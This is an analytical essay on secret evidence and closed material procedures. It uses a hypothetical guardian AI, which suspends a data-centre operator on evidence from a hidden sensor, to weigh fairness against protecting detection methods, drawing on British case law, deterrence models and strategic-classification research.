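# Secret evidence and closed procedures when a global AI enforcer must hide its detection methods

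## The right to see the case and the need to hide how it was found

Secret evidence is evidence that a court or other decision-maker relies on without showing it to the person it counts against. Governments use it mostly in national security cases, where an intelligence agency argues that disclosure would expose an informer or a technique. This conflicts with an old rule of fair procedure, that people should know the case against them and have a chance to answer it. Courts and legislatures in Britain, Canada and elsewhere have worked out different compromises. The same conflict would arise, and would probably be sharper, if an artificial intelligence enforced a few rules worldwide using detection methods that stop working once people know about them.

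### Proposals for a guardian AI

A "guardian AI", as the term is used here, is a hypothetical AI with authority to detect and stop violations of a limited set of rules worldwide. None exists, but the idea is about 25 years old and has several versions. An early one is the "Sysop Scenario" in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which a single AI acts as the underlying operating system for the Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled until they tried to harm someone. A person who tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at somebody's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky worried that a world of many independent superintelligences would sooner or later produce an aggressor, and that defences good enough to stop aggressors would also shield a community that tortured its own inhabitants.

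In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. This AI Nanny would hold back dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, though his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that never gives up control. Goertzel thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to engineer than a vastly superhuman AI that stays benevolent. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted this because making a nanny safe would mean solving most of the same problems.

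Two of the goals on Goertzel's list look like checks on the nanny's power, but they do little for a single accused firm. One is to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and the majority may not care what happens to one firm. The other is to stay open to suggestions that it has misread its own goals. That doesn't help a firm that says "I didn't do it", because the firm is disputing the facts rather than the goals.

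The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future invention let almost anyone destroy a city, only extremely effective policing, combined in some cases with strong global governance, could keep civilisation intact. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious activity, and a human officer decides what to do, perhaps after asking the wearer to explain. He does not recommend building it and gives no overall verdict, but he expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If that forecast is plausible, it matters what kind of hearing those innocent people would get.

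### The data-centre case

Suppose a guardian AI enforces a rule that operators must declare large training runs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data. It suspends a data-centre operator's chips for an undeclared run in March. It found the run through patterns in the site's power use, measured by a sensor that the operator does not know about. The operator says that the load was a weather simulation. This could be true, since weather models also keep many processors busy for long stretches.

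The operator, now the appellant, appeals and asks to see the evidence. The enforcer refuses, because an operator that learned about the sensor could disguise its power use next time and tell others how to do the same. The enforcer wants to protect its detection method, meaning the sensor, source, technique or threshold by which it found the violation. The case does not settle who is right about March.

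### Why the accused normally sees the evidence

In *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), the claimants said that British security services had been complicit in their detention and ill-treatment abroad, including at Guantanamo Bay. The government wanted to defend itself partly with material that the claimants would never see. The UK Supreme Court held that judges could not order such a procedure in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament authorised it. Lord Dyson wrote that neither side in a normal trial may rely on evidence that it keeps from the other. Each party has a right to know the opposing case and the evidence behind it, to respond, and to cross-examine the other side's witnesses.

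Excluding a party from a hearing is different from excluding the public. When a judge clears the press from the room, the parties still see everything and their rights stay the same. Lord Dyson accepted that courts may sit in private where justice requires it, but found it much harder to see how excluding one of the parties could ever be just.

Part of the reason is that secret evidence may simply be wrong. Under a closed procedure, one side largely controls which material reaches the judge and how it looks, and evidence that nobody has been able to challenge "may positively mislead", as Lord Kerr put it in *Al Rawi*. He was answering the government's argument, which he thought "deceptively attractive", that a judge who sees all the material must be better placed than one who sees only some of it. Suppose the sensor in the data-centre case had picked up the supply to the building next door,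 or had stamped February's readings with March's date. The operator's engineers might spot that in an afternoon, but a judge with only the enforcer's account would have little reason to check for it.

Even if every reading is correct, the conclusion can still be wrong, because the accused may know something that makes the facts look different. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this point in a 2009 case known as *AF (No 3)*. The case concerned control orders, which placed heavy restrictions on people whom the government suspected of terrorism but had not convicted. The government needed only reasonable suspicion. According to the Law Gazette's *Closed material* summary of the ruling, the grounds for suspicion may be overwhelming in one case and in another may rest on a misinterpretation that the suspect could clear up, and the judges did not think it satisfactory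 to leave even a very able judge to tell the two apart unaided. The weather simulation is an explanation of the kind a suspect could give. The sensor may have measured the power perfectly, but the operator has the job logs and the forecasts the machines produced.

Lord Hoffmann, who sat in the same case, was not persuaded, and agreed to the result only because the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on the point. Hoffmann observed that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal is usually not refuted. Hoffmann also recalled that seventeenth-century lawyers liked to cite Genesis, where God asks Adam whether he has eaten from the tree, although God already knows. Disclosure in a terrorism case may do great harm, however, whereas God lost nothing by asking.

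The point about cost is fair, and a guardian AI with a fragile sensor would be in the same position as the government. The point about rarity is weaker than it looks, because lawyers' experience that strong evidence rarely fails comes mainly from cases where the other side could challenge it. When the evidence stays closed, the person best able to refute it never gets the chance, so nobody can count how often it would have failed.

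Secrecy can also make people less willing to accept the outcome. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), about prisoners who wanted oral hearings, Lord Reed agreed that fair procedures tend to produce better decisions but denied that this was their only purpose. He said they also respect the dignity of the person affected, as Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* recounts, and spare that person the sense of injustice that comes from having no say. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* notes that he also identified the rule of law as a value they serve. In *AF (No 3)* the judges expected resentment to spread from the suspect to family and friends, and thought that the wider public needed to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

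An enforcer has its own interest in disclosing its case. In *Al Rawi*, the Court of Appeal warned that a government that won on secret evidence would probably have won a "pyrrhic victory", since few people would regard its name as cleared. A global enforcer would also have to convince states, which may stop cooperating if they do not believe its findings. Better sensors would make errors rarer, and perhaps false suspicions too, but an operator who loses to a perfectly accurate system without being given an explanation has still had no say in the outcome.

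The need for secrecy sometimes prevents a trial. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a registered police informer sued the police for payment, and the Court of Appeal threw out the claim because a fair trial would have required the police to disclose information that ought to stay confidential. Lord Dyson noted that this was the only case cited to the UK Supreme Court in which confidentiality had defeated the right to a trial altogether.

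### Five things an enforcer might hide

"Secret evidence" can mean very different things. In the data-centre case, the enforcer might want to conceal any of the following, and how badly this damages the operator's defence depends heavily on which it conceals.

| What the enforcer hides | In the data-centre case | What the operator cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The allegation | That the offence was an undeclared training run in March | Answer at all, except by a general denial |
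| The evidence | The power readings | Look for mistakes, or show that the readings fit a weather simulation |
| The source or sensor | The device that took the readings, and where it sits | Argue that the device was faulty or measured someone else's supply |
| The threshold or reasoning | How closely a load must resemble training before the enforcer acts | Argue that ordinary weather models cross the same line |
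| The existence of a capability | That the enforcer can read power use at the site at all | Know that there is a measurement to question |

Hiding the allegation does the most harm, and governments have done it. A man known as AF lived under a control order for more than three years. His solicitor told the New Law Journal that the essence of the case had not been disclosed in that time, beyond a statement of reasonable suspicion of some form of terrorism-related activity. A person can say very little in reply to an allegation that general. When the courts insisted on disclosure, the home secretary lifted the order rather than reveal the case.

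Judges have been more willing to let the state protect a source, though this depends on the type of proceedings. In *R v Davis* (2008) the House of Lords held that only Parliament could permit anonymous prosecution witnesses in a criminal trial, and Parliament soon passed a law to do so. A year later, in the control order cases, the same court accepted that it might be fair to conceal where the evidence had come from, provided that the suspect knew enough about the allegations to respond to them. Concealing a sensor also carries risk because, although it can't have a grudge against the accused as an anonymous witness might, it can be badly calibrated or pointed at the wrong building.

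"Threshold" can mean two things here. The rule's threshold is the size at which a training run must be declared. The detector's threshold is the degree of resemblance at which the enforcer decides to look more closely or to act. An enforcer can keep the detector's threshold secret and still publish the rule's. If it keeps both secret, it punishes operators under a law they have no means of following.

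**An enforcer can hide its detection method without hiding the allegation.** It can tell the operator that it is accused of an undeclared training run at a named site in March, without mentioning power use or sensors. The operator can then produce its job logs and forecasts for a judge to weigh. More detail can expose the method. If the enforcer alleged that the run began at 02:14 on the ninth and paused twice, the operator might work out that something had been measuring its electricity. In some cases, even the bare accusation would reveal the method. But when only part of the case is sensitive, the need to protect the method doesn't justify withholding the rest.

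Open material is what the enforcer shows the appellant. Only the judge, the enforcer's side and a special advocate see closed material. The special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded appellant. A hearing that uses closed material is called a closed material procedure. The British legal charity JUSTICE considers such hearings inherently unfair and at odds with a tradition of open, adversarial and equal proceedings. However, lawyers it consulted recognised that in limited circumstances they allow cases to go ahead that otherwise could not.

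The report next discusses the enforcer's case for hiding a detection method despite these drawbacks, and who should decide whether hiding it is justified. It then covers the closed hearing, the gist (a summary of closed material for the excluded party), and cases in which no summary is safe. After that, it reviews the record of errors in secret evidence and the experience of international bodies that have punished people and states based on intelligence. The remaining sections cover ways to prove a violation without exposing the method, the changes an AI enforcer would bring, and what closed procedures can and cannot secure.

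## Why an enforcer would hide its detection methods

An enforcer deters violations by making them a bad bet. Let p be the chance that it detects a violation, F the penalty, and b what the actor gains by breaking the rule. An actor who cares only about the expected payoff complies when

p × F ≥ b

Suppose the penalty F is 100 and the gain b is 20. If the enforcer detects 40% of undeclared training runs, the expected penalty is 40, so the data-centre operator complies. If an appeal then exposes the power sensor, operators learn to disguise their loads, and detection falls to 10%. The expected penalty drops to 10, less than the gain, so the operator goes ahead with the run.

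This operator is deterred as long as the probability of detection, p, stays above 0.2. A disclosure that cut p from 40% to 25% would not change its behaviour, though it would tempt others who stood to gain more than 25. An enforcer that argues disclosure would help violators therefore also has to claim that p would fall far enough to change behaviour.

The enforcer could respond to a leak by raising the penalty F instead, since a penalty of 200 restores deterrence at p = 0.1. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a similar trade-off for institutions that check claims on loan or college applications. In that model, too, people respond only to the product of detection and stakes. But an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more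 and punishes less. If the operator in the March case really was simulating the weather, it would face the doubled penalty because of somebody else's leak.

### Which methods stop working once people know about them

An operator that knows about a sensor may still find it too expensive to evade. Suppose disguising a training run costs the operator e and lowers the chance of detection to 10%. The run is then worth 20 − 10 − e, which is the gain minus the expected penalty and the cost of the disguise, so the operator goes ahead only if e is less than 10. If the disguise requires rebuilding the operator's power supply at a cost of more than 10, the enforcer could publish the sensor's blueprints and lose very little.

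A detection method is fragile if operators can easily evade it once they know how it works. An operator can route power around a sensor that covers only one feed. If it knows that the enforcer acts at a fixed threshold, it can run just below that threshold. Exposing an informant is worse, because the people the informant reported on may retaliate, and other potential informants will notice.

Random inspection remains much more effective when operators know about it. If inspectors randomly choose 40 of every 100 sites each month, an operator who knows this still faces a 40% chance of a visit, and the enforcer only has to keep the selection secret until the day. Some physical signals are also hard to avoid. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site drawing 50 megawatts must get rid of about 50 megawatts of heat, even if its operator knows about thermal cameras.

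Heat shows that the chips are busy but not what they are computing. To tell a training run from a weather model, the enforcer needs finer detail, such as how the load changes over time, and an operator can alter that pattern much more easily than the total. The enforcer would therefore probably rely on some fragile methods even if it preferred sturdy ones.

### Fish sellers in Chile

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested how quickly people learn to get round enforcement. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Vendors sell it at street markets, moving between neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week in groups called circuits. For the 2015 ban, the researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits for visits by government inspectors. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and owed a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

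Inspectors kept to a regular timetable in 39 of the inspected circuits, while the researchers varied the inspection day from week to week in the other 44. Mystery shoppers then made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections cut the chance that a shopper could buy it by 19.2 percentage points compared with the control markets. Inspections on a regular timetable cut it by 6.0 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If predictability made no difference, a gap that wide would turn up by chance about one time in 28. The gap seems to be partly due to vendors who kept selling at whichever of their markets the inspectors didn't visit, although the evidence for this is weaker because the inspectors chose which markets to visit.

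Vendors also learned what inspectors overlooked. Some kept their hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors rarely fined anyone for frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks. Shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

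More frequent inspection may have backfired. Weekly visits cut sales by 16.2 points, while twice-weekly visits cut them by only 7.0. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that the extra visits gave vendors more chances to learn how inspections worked, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

The experiment is good evidence that a guardian AI should hide its inspection schedule, but much weaker evidence that it should refuse to disclose a method on appeal. The vendors found the loophole for frozen fish within a month by watching inspectors at work, and a closed court would not have slowed them down. The study also tested a campaign that needed no secrecy, which used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake in September. The campaign cut sales by 13.1 points, compared with 13.0 for inspections alone, though both estimates are imprecise. According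 to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial, the Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

### What computer scientists have found about hiding a rule

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their behaviour to suit a known classifier, meaning a rule that sorts cases into categories such as "training run" and "weather simulation". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015, published 2016) set out the basic model. Its opening example is a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. In the model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and people alter their features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The decision-maker therefore tries to choose a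 rule that will still be accurate after these changes.

An enforcer can sometimes publish its rule in full and still make correct decisions. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants score from 1 to 100 and deserve to pass if they score at least 50. An applicant gains 1 unit by passing and loses a third of a unit for each point they fake, so nobody will fake three points. The examiner publishes a pass mark of 52. Applicants on 49 would need three more points, so they stay put, while those on 50 and 51 fake the points they need and pass. Every decision is correct, but the applicants on 50 and 51 had to fake points to get a pass they already deserved.

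Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" to gaming, because a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions it produces. Later authors have found that hiding a rule can also increase a decision-maker's error. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this additional error the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is positive.

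Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can see past rules but not the current one, like students who know last year's admission cut-offs. These people respond to a weighted average of the old rules, so they move in directions the decision-maker did not plan for, and some change their features when they wouldn't have if they had known the current rule. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that depends on how long people remember old rules, or on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike.

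I would not lean too hard on these results in the data-centre case.

Shao and colleagues assume that some fixed rule would sort everyone correctly even after people had responded to it. No such rule exists if a software patch can easily make a training run look exactly like a weather model. Hardt and colleagues themselves accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. These models also measure average error across many applicants. A guardian AI might instead face a few rich and determined violators, and missing one could matter more than many small errors.

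According to *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), the effect of strategic behaviour on what a classifier can learn is still poorly understood after more than a decade of work. Gaming a published rule may also be getting easier, because people can ask a language model how best to respond to such a rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) studies people who do this.

### Appeals as probes

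A disclosure that is harmless on its own may become harmful when someone combines it with others. This is called the mosaic effect, and appeals can easily produce it.

Suppose the enforcer scores every computing load from 1 to 1,000 for its resemblance to training, and acts on any load that scores 650 or more. Operators can estimate their own scores but don't know the threshold. Each ruling reveals only whether a load's score reached it. An operator brings a case with a score of 500 and learns that it fell below, so the threshold is above 500. A second case, at 750, reaches the threshold, and a third, at 625, falls below it. These three rulings cut the possible thresholds from 1,000 to 125, and each further ruling can halve what remains. Ten rulings are enough to find the threshold, because ten halvings can narrow up to 1,024 possibilities to one.

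Ten firms could each bring one appeal and pool what they learned, so that no judge saw anything suspicious. They wouldn't have to break the rule to do this. An operator could make a genuine weather simulation look like training, win its appeal on the facts, and still learn that its load had exceeded the detection threshold. If the enforcer takes no action, an operator that knows it was being monitored can infer, without going to court, that its load was below the threshold.

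A real detector would weigh many features at once, which makes the search harder. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, calculates how many queries the search needs. If the searcher sees only outcomes, the number can grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the searcher will tolerate. If the answers also hint at how close a case was to the line, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 queries versus 10, before multiplying by a factor for the complexity of the rule.

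The most revealing hint is a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "You would have passed if your load had varied 4% more." In Gaikwad's experiments on seven classification tasks, locating the decision boundary with outcomes and counterfactuals took up to 200 times fewer queries than with a published method that used outcomes alone. This creates a problem for appeals, because a counterfactual is also close to what an honest appellant most wants to know.

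Governments have long used the mosaic effect to resist disclosure. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial as a description of the world, but notes that people usually use it as an argument. WNYC Studios reported that the legal scholar David Pozen, who traced its history in the Yale Law Journal in 2005, thought it especially prone to abuse. The argument is easy to abuse because almost any piece of information could reveal something when combined with others. An enforcer that relies on it should be able to explain which rulings could be combined, how, and what the combination would expose.

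### Making the answers less useful

An enforcer could try to defeat the search by randomizing its threshold so that some answers are unreliable, but this would only slow the search down. A formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that the searcher needs about 19 rulings rather than ten if one answer in ten is wrong, and about 84 if three in ten are wrong, an error rate no court could justify to protect a threshold.

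A better version draws a new threshold for each case, for example between 600 and 700, and applies it honestly. Answers are then uncertain only within that range. Searchers can still find the range by repeating their queries. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes this strategy for problems where the noise is worst near the true answer.

But finding the band helps operators less than finding a fixed threshold. Once they have located a fixed threshold of 650, they can safely train at 649. With the random threshold, a load that scores 620 has a 20% chance of exceeding it, which is enough to deter at F = 100 and b = 20. The operator has to stay below 620 even if the enforcer publishes the whole scheme, so the benefit comes mostly from randomness and hardly at all from secrecy. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*,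 likewise prove that the best randomised classifier is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

Braverman and Garg identify two obstacles to using a random threshold. The law may require identical cases to have identical outcomes, which randomness violates. And once people stop gaming the rule, the decision-maker can improve its accuracy by secretly returning to a sharp cut-off, so the public has to trust it not to. Using the random threshold to decide whom to inspect, and a fixed public rule to decide whom to punish, would considerably ease the fairness problem.

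If the enforcer withheld its reasons for each ruling for a year, finding the threshold through ten successive rulings would take ten years, and the enforcer might have replaced the sensor by then. Firms that worked together could find it faster. Nine firms with scores of 100, 200 and so on up to 900 would narrow the threshold to a range of 100 in one round. Nine more would narrow it to a range of ten, and another nine would find it, so the 27 cases would take three rounds, or three years.

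Delay also hides less than it seems to. Operators see at once whether the enforcer has suspended their chips. Gaikwad treats a deferral or a referral to manual review as a signal, and if the enforcer defers mainly borderline cases, a searcher can infer from each deferral that the boundary is near. Most importantly, an appellant whose business has stopped needs the reasons immediately. Delay makes most sense for publishing the reasons, which can wait until the case is over.

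The enforcer could instead report on appeals in batches, without saying which result belongs to which case. This works poorly if one coalition filed every case in the batch and knows the scores. If the enforcer reports that six of nine cases fell below the threshold, the coalition can infer that these were the six lowest. If the sixth and seventh lowest scored 600 and 700, the threshold lies between those scores. Adding other parties' cases, whose scores the coalition doesn't know, would make the count less revealing. But grouped reasons don't explain each appellant's own case, so they suit annual reports better than judgments.

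*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more helpful approach, in which the decision-maker releases true but incomplete information. Some releases help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too. An enforcer might publish a list of records that weather modellers normally keep and that someone disguising a training run as weather modelling would struggle to fake.

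### The case against secrecy

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, in the nineteenth century, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak, and outsiders cannot check a secret design for flaws, while a key is small and easy to change after a leak.

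Applied to enforcement, the principle means that an enforcer should rely on the secrets that are easiest to replace. The date of a random inspection is a good key because it is easy to change. A unique sensor that took five years to build is a bad one, because a single leak makes it useless. The loophole for frozen fish was a flaw in the system, and the inspectors' employers might have closed it sooner if outsiders had been able to study the inspection rules.

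The analogy is limited because a good cipher rests on a mathematical problem that remains hard when everyone knows the design, and many sensors have nothing comparable behind them. If the only sensor that can distinguish training from weather modelling is easy to fool, applying Kerckhoffs's principle shows that the enforcer's system is weak but doesn't provide a stronger one. Until the enforcer has a stronger system, it may reasonably want to keep the weak one secret.

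Publicity can also deter by itself. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance of detection that the actor believes in. If the enforcer catches 40% of violators but operators think it catches 10%, they will violate the rule, and the enforcer will end up punishing runs it could have prevented. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that, in their model, hidden checks never deter more than openly announced ones at the same expected cost. They assume that people don't overestimate hidden checks, but people might well overestimate a secretive enforcer's ability to catch them. The extra deterrence could vanish once a few violators were widely known to have escaped detection.

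An enforcer can, however, publicize its detection rate and still protect its sensor. It could let outside inspectors stage undeclared training runs at sites it doesn't know about, then publish the share it finds. Operators would learn that p is 0.4 without learning how the enforcer achieves it.

Most troublingly, the enforcer may be hiding a bad method. Cryptographers treat a secret algorithm as a warning sign of a bogus product, and an enforcer whose sensor confuses neighbouring buildings would gain at least as much from secrecy as one whose sensor is excellent. The method might also be illegal, for example if the "sensor" is software that the enforcer planted in the operator's equipment in breach of the rules that authorise the enforcer. *Rays of Sunlight in a Shadow War* (Kreimer, 2007) describes four cases in which critics of American counter-terrorism policy used freedom of information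 law to expose abuses that the government had hidden.

In each of these situations, the enforcer can refuse to disclose its method on the grounds that disclosure would help violators. That may be true even if a sensor is broken or unlawful, because it can still catch people who don't know about it. The appellant can't tell from outside whether the enforcer is protecting a sound method or hiding a bad one, so someone independent has to examine the method before accepting that it should stay secret.

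## Who decides what may stay secret

British judges once let ministers decide which evidence could stay secret. In 1939 the submarine *Thetis* sank during sea trials in Liverpool Bay, killing 99 men. Bereaved families sued the shipbuilder and asked for the submarine's plans, which the Admiralty refused to release. In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942), the House of Lords held that a minister's objection was final if made in the proper form. It abandoned that rule in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968). A former probationary constable, acquitted of stealing a torch, had sued for malicious prosecution, and the Home Secretary objected to releasing reports that the constable's superiors had written about him. The judges read the reports themselves and ordered their release.

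Judges have generally had the last word since then, but Parliament has sometimes narrowed what they may do with it.

### Two rules for the same document

Public interest immunity (PII) lets a court keep a document out of a case altogether when disclosing it would harm the public interest. Suppose the enforcer in the data-centre case claimed PII for its power readings. The judge would ask whether the readings matter to the dispute, which they plainly do, and whether showing them to the operator would seriously harm a public interest, such as the enforcer's ability to catch violators. If so, the judge would weigh that harm against the harm to justice from deciding the appeal without the readings. If the harm to justice is greater, the enforcer has to disclose the readings or give up the part of its case that they concern. Otherwise the readings stay out of the case, and the enforcer can't use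 them to prove that the run took place.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 introduced a different rule for the UK's higher civil courts. A judge may allow a closed material procedure only if it serves the fair and effective administration of justice in that case, so some weighing takes place at the start. Once the procedure begins, the judge must let the government withhold any document whose disclosure would damage national security, however badly the other side needs it, and the government can still rely on that document. The judge must consider ordering a summary for the other side, but the summary can't contain anything damaging either.

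Judges don't put numbers on these harms, but numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose disclosing the readings would do 3 units of harm to detection, and withholding them would do 8 units of harm to the fairness of the appeal. Under PII, the operator sees the readings because 8 is more than 3. If the rule in the 2013 Act applied to the enforcer's secrets, the judge would ask only whether the 3 units of harm were real. If they were, the operator would not see the readings, however great the harm to fairness.

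The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence agencies, has a similar rule. Rule 7(1), quoted in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), requires it to prevent disclosures that are contrary to the public interest or prejudicial to national security, the detection of serious crime and a few other interests. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) reports that in *Salama and Dhbah v Security Service* (2025) the tribunal treated this as "an absolute prohibition" on making public anything that would damage national security.

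When a document is withheld under public interest immunity (PII), neither the enforcer nor the operator can use it. An enforcer whose case depends on the document therefore has a reason to work out how much it can safely disclose. In a closed procedure, the enforcer can still rely on the document, so it gives up very little by asking for secrecy.

The comparison can reverse for a document that would embarrass the enforcer, such as a calibration report showing that the sensor drifts. PII would exclude that report from the case unless the judge thought the operator's need for it outweighed the need for secrecy, and the enforcer would probably welcome the exclusion. In a closed procedure, the judge could read the report and rule for the operator, although the operator might never learn why it had won.

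### Why the British government wanted closed evidence

The 2013 Act was largely a response to *Al Rawi*, the Guantanamo damages case. The government held hundreds of thousands of documents that might be relevant, and expected to spend years working out which of them PII should cover. A successful PII claim would also stop the government from using the evidence itself, even if it was a secret report showing that an officer had behaved properly. Ministers argued that they would have to fight such cases without their best evidence, or else pay people whose claims they could have defeated.

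In *Al Rawi*, the government settled with the claimants in November 2010, paying them without admitting liability. The Supreme Court still heard the question of closed evidence as a point of principle.

The settlement is weak evidence for the government's argument. The government may have had a good defence that it couldn't use, or a poor one that it preferred not to air, and people who haven't seen the documents can't tell which. Lord Dyson also thought that PII treated the two sides equally. If the judge orders disclosure, both parties and the court can use the document, and if the judge refuses, none of them can. A closed procedure lets the court and only one party use it.

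But excluding evidence for both parties can still produce the wrong result. If the power readings are the only proof of the March run and they are excluded, a guilty operator gets its chips back. A closed procedure is attractive mainly because it avoids this, and it would appeal to a guardian AI at least as much as it did to ministers.

### When judges accept the government's word

Whichever rule applies, someone has to estimate the harm disclosure would do, and judges usually accept the government's estimate. In April 2025 Singh and Johnson, citing rulings from *Rehman* (2001) to *Begum* (2021), said that the executive may take a precautionary view of risks to national security and that courts must give its assessments particular weight.

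The Administrative Court Blog cites institutional capacity and democratic accountability as the reasons. An intelligence agency knows what its adversaries have probably worked out already, and a judge can't easily learn that from one case. If the assessment is wrong, people may be killed, and voters can remove a minister for that but not a judge. A guardian AI might understand the weaknesses of its own sensors far better than any judge, but nobody would have elected it. The accountability argument would therefore apply only if some accountable body had adopted the assessment as its own.

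The tribunal has described the strength of this deference in different ways. Singh and Johnson considered themselves bound to accept the Home Secretary's conclusion unless it was irrational or involved some other error of public law. In *Salama*, the tribunal said it would make the assessment itself, while giving the government's view "considerable weight or great respect". The difference would matter if a judge thought disclosure would probably do no harm but could see how a sensible official might disagree. The *Salama* wording seems to let that judge order disclosure, but Singh and Johnson's does not.

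Even under the stricter wording, judges can reject an assessment that contains a serious logical or methodological error. They can also lose confidence in the people who prepared it. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, trace this point to a 2025 High Court ruling, *Attorney General v BBC*, which followed false evidence from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The court held that the respect owed to an assessment depends on confidence in the process behind it.

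That ruling also dealt with "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND), the policy under which a government refuses to say whether a source, operation or capability exists. A party that relies on NCND must tell the court about any arguable departure from it, including whether anyone authorised the departure.

### The order to Apple

In November 2026, the British government lost an argument about its "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy because the tribunal didn't believe that ministers and officials had kept to the policy. The case began with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud service. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) explains that the setting keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the protected data even when it receives a lawful request.

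In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice. Such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when it receives a warrant, which can include the ability to remove encryption. As Keenan and Basri explain, the notice doesn't authorise surveillance by itself. The company may not reveal that it has received one without the Home Secretary's permission. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection setting from British users and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

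The government wanted to keep even the existence of this challenge secret, and asked the tribunal not to list the first hearing publicly. Singh and Johnson replied that an entirely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step", and they published a listing without the parties' names. The following month they refused to hide who the parties were and what the case was about, because the government had failed even their deferential test. They gave their detailed reasons only in a judgment private to the parties.

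For a time the tribunal planned to leave the existence of the notice unresolved. According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, it would proceed on "assumed facts" so that it could hear the arguments in public without making either side disclose details of the notice. The judges would ask whether such a notice would be lawful if the Home Secretary had issued one. The tribunal had done the same after Edward Snowden leaked details of British surveillance programmes. This works well for questions of law. A guardian AI's court could use it to decide in public whether the enforcer may ever monitor a data centre's electricity without telling the operator, but not to settle a factual dispute such as whether a sensor had measured the wrong building.

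The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought their own claim. In *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*, Privacy International welcomed an open hearing but called the government's continued silence "unsupportable" because people everywhere were discussing the order.

American politicians were among them. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, in a post that drew more than three million views. Britain later issued a new notice. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, dates the notice to July 2026 and describes it as covering only Apple's British customers, but the Financial Times had reported a new order in September 2025. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim after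 what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

The government could still rely on NCND elsewhere. In February 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner let the Home Office neither confirm nor deny that it held information about the reported notice, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). That decision rested on a freedom of information exemption for material connected with the security bodies, which applies whether or not disclosure would cause harm, whereas the tribunal had to consider harm.

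In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard argument in three parts that September. All the parties attended the open part. The campaign groups could not attend the private part, and neither they nor Apple could attend the closed part. Jason Beer, a barrister instructed by the tribunal, argued for the absent parties' interests. The judges then wrote open, private and closed judgments, but could publish only the open one.

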